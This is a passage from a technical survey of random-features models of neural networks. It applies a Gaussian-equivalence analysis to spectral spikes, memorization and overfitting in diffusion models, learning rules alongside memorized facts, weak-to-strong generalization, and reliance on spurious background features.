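This spike can be visible only if its singular value is at least comparable to those of the noise in the features, which are of order √n + √p. For random weights, f·m is about r/√d, so the linear term has entries of about that size and a singular value of about r√(np/d). If n and p are proportional to d, linear spikes can therefore appear at a fixed r. The quadratic term has entries of about r²/d and a singular value of about r²√(np)/d, which in this regime reaches the size of the noise only when r is of order d^(1/4). Refinetti's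 random features begin to beat chance at the same growth rate. If n and p are proportional to d², the quadratic spike can appear at a fixed r.

In a simulation with ReLU, 5,000 examples, d = p = 15,000 and r = 6, two eigenvalues separated from the bulk at the positions the theory predicted. Their eigenvectors sorted the examples into the four clusters, again arranged as a square with the same label at opposite corners. No straight line could separate the labels, although a classifier that knew the centres would make about two mistakes per 100,000 examples.

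Cranston and colleagues proved the following results for the alignment between spikes and labels, provided that the spike is strong enough to leave the bulk:

| Squared distance r² | Number of examples | First-layer weights | Spike aligned with labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Proportional to d | Random | No |
| Of order √n | Proportional to d | Random | Yes |
| Fixed | Proportional to d | Random plus a low-rank term | Yes |
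| Fixed | Proportional to d² | Random | Yes |

The average of σ″ is √2·c₂, which is zero for tanh because tanh is odd. So with tanh, no amount of separation, data or low-rank structure in their framework produces a spike that a linear classifier could use.

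## Memorization, weak teachers and spurious correlations in the random features model

Since 2025, theorists have used the Gaussian equivalent to study behaviour first seen in large models, such as image generators that copy their training data. They replace the large network with random features and calculate what the linear part and the noise part each contribute. Large networks also train their features, so these results may not carry over to them.

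### When a diffusion model starts to copy its training images

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers mix a training image x with Gaussian noise ξ,

$$y=\sqrt{1-\Delta}\;x+\sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi ,$$

and the network learns to predict ξ from y. The network that minimizes this training loss exactly is useless as a generator, because it only reproduces training images unless n is exponentially large in d. Real diffusion models mostly avoid this, although many have enough parameters to memorize their data.

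Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, traced the reason to training time. They trained U-Nets, the standard networks for this task, on up to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. For a U-Net with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images appeared only after about 300 steps per image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Memorization time grew in proportion to n even when every step used the whole training set, so the delay does not come from seeing each image less often.

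In the random features version, d output layers share the same frozen features, and each predicts one coordinate of ξ. The images are Gaussian vectors. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance again determine how fast training proceeds, but here the covariance is an average over the n training images and all the noise one could add to them.

The usual Gaussian equivalent needs one change. Two noisy copies of the same image have similar features, so their noise terms cannot be independent. The preactivations of the two copies have correlation 1 − Δ, and the rule for Hermite polynomials of correlated Gaussians then gives their noise terms the correlation

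$$q=\frac{1}{\mu_*^2}\sum_{k\ge2}c_k^2\,(1-\Delta)^k .$$

For tanh, q is 0.51 at Δ = 0.18 and 0.93 at Δ = 0.02. Each training image therefore has a noise vector of variance qμ*² that all its copies share, much like a fingerprint. The rest of the noise changes from copy to copy and averages out to a multiple of the identity. If p is larger than n and n is much larger than d, the spectrum has these parts:

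| Number of eigenvalues | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| d | About μ1²p/d | Linear part |
| n | From μ*²[1 − q + q(1 − √(p/n))²] to μ*²[1 − q + q(1 + √(p/n))²] | Fingerprints |
| p − n − d | μ*²(1 − q) | Remaining noise, with no effect on the training or test loss |

For Gaussian images, the best prediction of ξ is linear in y, so the network generalizes as soon as it has fitted the linear part, and the time this takes does not depend on n. The network memorizes by fitting the fingerprint directions. Their eigenvalues are about qμ*²p/n when p is much larger than n, so the memorization time grows in proportion to n. With tanh, Δ = 0.18 and 64 features per dimension, the linear part takes about 15 time units. The slowest fingerprint directions take about 2,600 with four images per dimension, 5,900 with eight and 12,900 with sixteen. Once n exceeds p, the network has too few features to memorize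 the images, however long it trains.

The calculation requires fixed features, because the covariance would otherwise change during training. The conclusion seems to hold when the features are learned too, since the U-Nets showed the same two timescales with all their layers trained. Those U-Nets had 1 to 16 million parameters and were trained by stochastic gradient descent. Most diffusion models use the Adam optimizer instead. Bonnaire and colleagues also found both timescales with Adam on synthetic data, after far fewer steps.

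### Why overfitting harms diffusion models

Training a diffusion model is a least-squares regression. Very wide networks can fit regression data exactly and still predict well, but diffusion models get much worse when they are trained for too long. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, attribute the difference to the number m of noisy copies of each image. Ordinary regression corresponds to m = 1, whereas standard image models are trained on each image with about 2,000 different noise vectors.

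They fixed m noise vectors for each image and computed the test loss from the Gaussian equivalent with correlated noise. With almost no ridge penalty and large m, the loss falls with the number of features p until p is about n. It then rises to a peak at p = nm, where the network first fits every noisy copy. Past the peak it falls again, but only to a plateau above its earlier minimum. With m = 1 the plateau is below that minimum, but overparameterization already does harm at m = 2.

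A short calculation shows where the harm comes from. For Gaussian images of variance 1, the best prediction for a new image is √Δ·y. For a training image xᵢ, however, the noise is exactly

$$\xi=\frac{y-\sqrt{1-\Delta}\;x_i}{\sqrt\Delta}.$$

This is a linear function of y plus a constant that depends on the image. Once p exceeds n, the network can use the fingerprints to supply the constants, so it learns to multiply y by 1/√Δ instead of √Δ. At Δ = 0.18 these factors are 2.35 and 0.43. A new image has a new fingerprint, so the constant is wrong, and the wrong factor alone adds 3.7 to the mean squared error per coordinate. The best possible error is 0.82, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The two factors are further apart at smaller Δ, which is consistent with the higher plateau that Urfin and colleagues found at low noise levels.

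The decomposition of the error into bias and variance agrees with this. The variance peaks at p = nm and then decays, as in regression. The bias starts to grow at about p = n and does not decrease again. The network generalizes only to new noise on the training images.

They tested this on U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on n = 2,048 faces with m = 8 fixed noise vectors each. The test loss again peaked and then plateaued above its earlier minimum. The peak was near nmd parameters, about 17 million. This matches p = nm in the random features model, which has pd trained weights, but they do not expect the match to hold for U-Nets in general. In practice m is so large that real models are smaller than the peak size and still on the rising part of the curve.

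Large models are still the better choice with regularization. With the best ridge penalty for each width, the test loss of the random features model falls steadily as p grows. With early stopping, the U-Nets' test loss also fell steadily as they grew, but a separate measure of image quality still rose and fell.

Overfitting is therefore harmful even when the features aren't fixed, though some details differ. Unlike with random features, the height of the U-Net's peak depends on n, and the U-Net's bias also has a peak. A model can also overfit without copying. Hugo Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues showed in 2026 that very wide networks trained close to their initial weights overfit long before they generate copies.

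### Learning a rule and its exceptions

A language model should learn that "jump" becomes "jumped" and also remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple version of this task. The inputs x are Gaussian, and most labels follow a rule, the sign of β·x, but a fraction ε of the labels, called facts, are random. During training the facts look exactly like label noise, but at test time the network has to reproduce these random training labels as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

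The network learns the rule through the linear part of the features and stores the facts through the noise part. In a very wide network, the noise features' contributions nearly cancel on a new input, so the linear part determines the prediction. On a training example, the noise features take the same values as during training, so the network can recall that example's label. If the penalty goes to zero, an infinitely wide network recalls every fact for any μ* above zero.

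The best balance follows from the earlier result that a wide network acts like linear ridge regression with a built-in penalty of μ*²/μ1². A linear function can explain a share (2/π)(1 − ε)² of the label variance, and the rest acts as noise. The best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal, so the network needs no explicit penalty if

$$\frac{\mu_*^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1 .$$

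At this ratio, square-loss training learns the rule as well as any activation and penalty allow, and it stores every fact. At larger ratios, the network still stores the facts but learns the rule less well. At smaller ratios, it needs an explicit penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and it then fails to store some facts. The values in the table come from the formulas of Farné and colleagues for very wide networks, with ε = 0.1 and 2.2 examples per dimension. With the best penalty, every network in the table gets the rule wrong on 20.8% of new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

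| Activation | μ*²/μ1² | Facts forgotten at the best penalty for the rule | Rule error if the network stores every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 24% | Cannot store them all |
| erf | 0.09 | 17% | 22.1% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 1.3% | 21.2% |
| sign | 0.57 | Under 0.001% | 20.9% |
| Best ratio | 0.94 | None | 20.8% |

The conflict is therefore mild for ReLU here. With hinge loss, no activation both reaches the lowest possible rule error and stores every fact. With square loss, the rule error falls only as 1/√(n/d) for every activation, while the best possible method, which does not have to store the facts, achieves d/n. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that rate while storing the facts.

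They also built the task from photographs. Cats and dogs followed the rule, and automobiles, 20% of the training set, got random labels. The conflict remained with a fixed Gaussian kernel. They then trained convolutional networks, froze the features and refitted the output layer with different penalties. With the random features of an untrained two-layer network, the output layer that was best at telling cats from dogs got many of the automobiles' labels wrong. With the trained features of a four-layer network, the best output layer got all 1,228 right and classified new cats and dogs much more accurately.

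The conflict between rules and facts thus depends heavily on the features being fixed. It is unknown how training removes this conflict, and the experiment does not show that depth is the cause.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Collin Burns and colleagues reported in 2024 that a strong model trained on labels from a much weaker teacher can perform much better than its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, reproduced it with two random features models that differ only in width. The narrow teacher is trained on unlimited correct data, so all its error comes from having too few features. The much wider student is trained only on the teacher's predictions.

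Suppose the target has variance 1 and the teacher has test error L. The teacher's function is the projection of the target onto the functions the teacher can represent. By Pythagoras' theorem, the teacher's function equals (1 − L) times the target plus an error that is uncorrelated with the target and has variance L(1 − L). If L = 0.1, the teacher's function is 0.9 times the target plus an error of variance 0.09. The missing 10% of the target adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error, for a total of 0.1.

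The student can avoid most of the error pattern by stopping early. If the target lies in the directions where the student's features vary most, and most of the teacher's errors lie elsewhere, the student learns the shrunken target before it learns the errors. If it stops between the two, its error is about L². An infinitely wide student that trains forever reproduces the teacher, including its errors.

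Medvedev and colleagues proved that if the teacher's error is L, the student's error can be about L² for linear networks and about L^1.49 for ReLU networks, but never below ¾L². This lower bound is 0.0075 for a teacher with an error of 0.1 and 0.61 for one with an error of 0.9, so a student cannot become good by learning from a nearly useless teacher.

This left a gap between 1.49 and 2 for ReLU, which *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* closes under an assumption. Let x_k be the eigenvalues of the kernel that the features approach at infinite width and β_k the target's coefficients. With κ set by the teacher's width p through Σx_k/(x_k + κ) = p, the errors are

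$$L=\sum_k\beta_k^2\,\frac{\kappa}{x_k+\kappa},\qquad L_{\text{student}}(t)=\sum_k\beta_k^2\Big(\frac{\kappa+x_ke^{-x_kt}}{x_k+\kappa}\Big)^2+s(t)\sum_k\beta_k^2\,\frac{\kappa x_k}{(x_k+\kappa)^2}.$$

The last sum is the variance of the teacher's error pattern, and s(t) is the share of it that the student has learned by training time t. The first term of the student's error falls with time and the second rises. Their sum is never below L².

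For ReLU features and a target made of polynomials of a single degree k (with k = 1 or even), if the teacher has d^α features with α > k, its error L is about d^(−(α−k)) and the student's error reaches the order of L². The proof assumes that one can replace the coordinates of the features with Gaussian variables, and simulations agree closely with the formulas. If the target mixes degrees, the improvement can be smaller, because the best time to stop training differs between degrees.

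According to Medvedev and colleagues, the limit of ¾L² holds for any fixed teacher and student features, not only random ones, even if pretraining has made the student's more informative. It does not cover a student whose output weights start from pretrained values, as in language model fine-tuning, so such students could gain more. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that a student that learns its features can also outperform its teacher, in the case of a two-layer ReLU convolutional network that learns from a linear one.

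### Relying on the background

A classifier trained on photographs of boats may rely on the blue water behind them. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, model each input as an object part and a background part. The label depends only on the object, but the object and background are correlated. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they keep the background, swap in an unrelated object, and compute the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. If C is zero, the background alone does not push the output towards the label.

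Linear regression without a penalty has C = 0 on average when there are more examples than inputs, because its estimates are unbiased. A ridge penalty changes this because, when an object coordinate and a background coordinate are strongly correlated, splitting the weight between them gives similar predictions with a shorter weight vector, and so a smaller penalty.

Their general formula uses the effective penalty κ from the account of double descent. Suppose that each object coordinate is correlated with one background coordinate, with correlation 0.8, and that all coordinates have variance 1. For a target of variance 1, the formula reduces to

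$$C=\frac{0.64\,\kappa}{(1+\kappa)^2-0.64}.$$

C rises from zero to a maximum of 0.2 at κ = 0.6. It then falls because a very large penalty shrinks every output towards zero. Doubling the standard deviation of the background coordinates raises the maximum to 0.35. Bombari and Mondelli interpret large variance as a form of simplicity, and the model relies more on a background that varies strongly in a few directions.

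They proved that the penalty with the lowest test loss always lies where C is positive and still rising with the penalty. Lowering the penalty from that point reduces the reliance on the background but raises the test loss on data like the training data, so relying on the background helps as long as boats keep appearing on water.

A random features model gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs, with a penalty that depends on the number of features. Earlier equivalence theorems covered only training and test error, so Bombari and Mondelli had to prove this for the predictions themselves. The equivalence implies that a nonlinear network relies on the background even without an explicit penalty, because μ*² acts as a penalty. With correlation 0.8 and three examples per input coordinate, the built-in penalty of an infinitely wide network gives C of about 0.15 for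 ReLU and 0.05 for tanh.

In experiments on Color-MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten 0 or 1 is correlated with the digit, C rose and fell with the penalty as it did for Gaussian data. The trade-off between C and test loss is a result about ridge regression and applies to neural networks only if their features are fixed. Training the first layer makes the penalty weaker in some directions than in others, and this change could make a network rely more or less on the background.
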